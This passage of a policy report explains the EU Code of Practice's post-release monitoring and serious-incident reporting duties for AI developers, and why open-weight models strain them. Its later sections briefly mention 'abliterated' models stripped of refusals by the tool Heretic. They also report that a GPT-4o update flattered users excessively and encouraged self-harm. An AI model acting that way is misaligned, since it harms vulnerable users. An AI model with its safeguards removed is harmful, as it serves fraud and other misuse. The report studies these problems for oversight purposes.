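Measure 3.5 of the Code requires companies that sign it to gather information about a model's capabilities and effects after release. Its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and support for outside research. Companies can also search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media to see how people use the model. These methods don't require access to users' devices, so they can be used for models with open weights. Companies must consider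 the Code's examples but don't have to use all of them.

Under Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, companies should check police reports, news, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other developers how to report problems. If a model led to serious harm, directly or indirectly, the company has to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within a fixed time.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
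|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that hosts its model may find out from its own logs. With open weights, it may never find out, and then no deadline applies. Even if the police tell the company about a case, it may not be able to explain the cause. The Code asks for an analysis that includes the prompts that led to the harmful output, and these may exist only on the user's computer. Companies have to report what they know and state what is missing.

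The chapter contains no general exemption for open weights, but it adjusts some duties. Companies must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. They can give outside evaluators access by letting them download the model. As one safety measure, the Code suggests limiting access to the model for a period before publishing its weights.

Under Measure 4.2, the company is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. A recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

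### What a finding can still change

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn from people who had downloaded it.

Stopping further downloads can still slow a harmful model's spread, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests also offering a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner. A replacement works best for accidental failures, because a hospital whose model mistranslates dosages will want the corrected version if it hears about it, while someone who uses the model for fraud has no reason to switch.

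Model-sharing sites can remove some modified copies. Three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so removing those accounts would have more effect than removing three original authors, most of whom published only one model. But about 4,000 copies from other accounts would have remained. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if model-sharing sites removed abliterated models.

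Other findings lead to responses that don't involve the model. The owner of an exposed Ollama server can close it to the internet by changing one setting. ESET published identifying codes for seven PromptLock files, so other security companies can recognize those files, but not new versions. Banks can warn customers about a new kind of scam call no matter which model wrote the script.

Evidence of misuse can also change what the developer releases next. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that removing dangerous material from a model's training data could be over ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defenses added after training. Developers can only remove the material before training, so evidence that people misuse one model in biology helps them protect the next one.

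Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has a last chance to watch how people use the model and hold it back if needed. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then offered wider access through its own servers. The company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.
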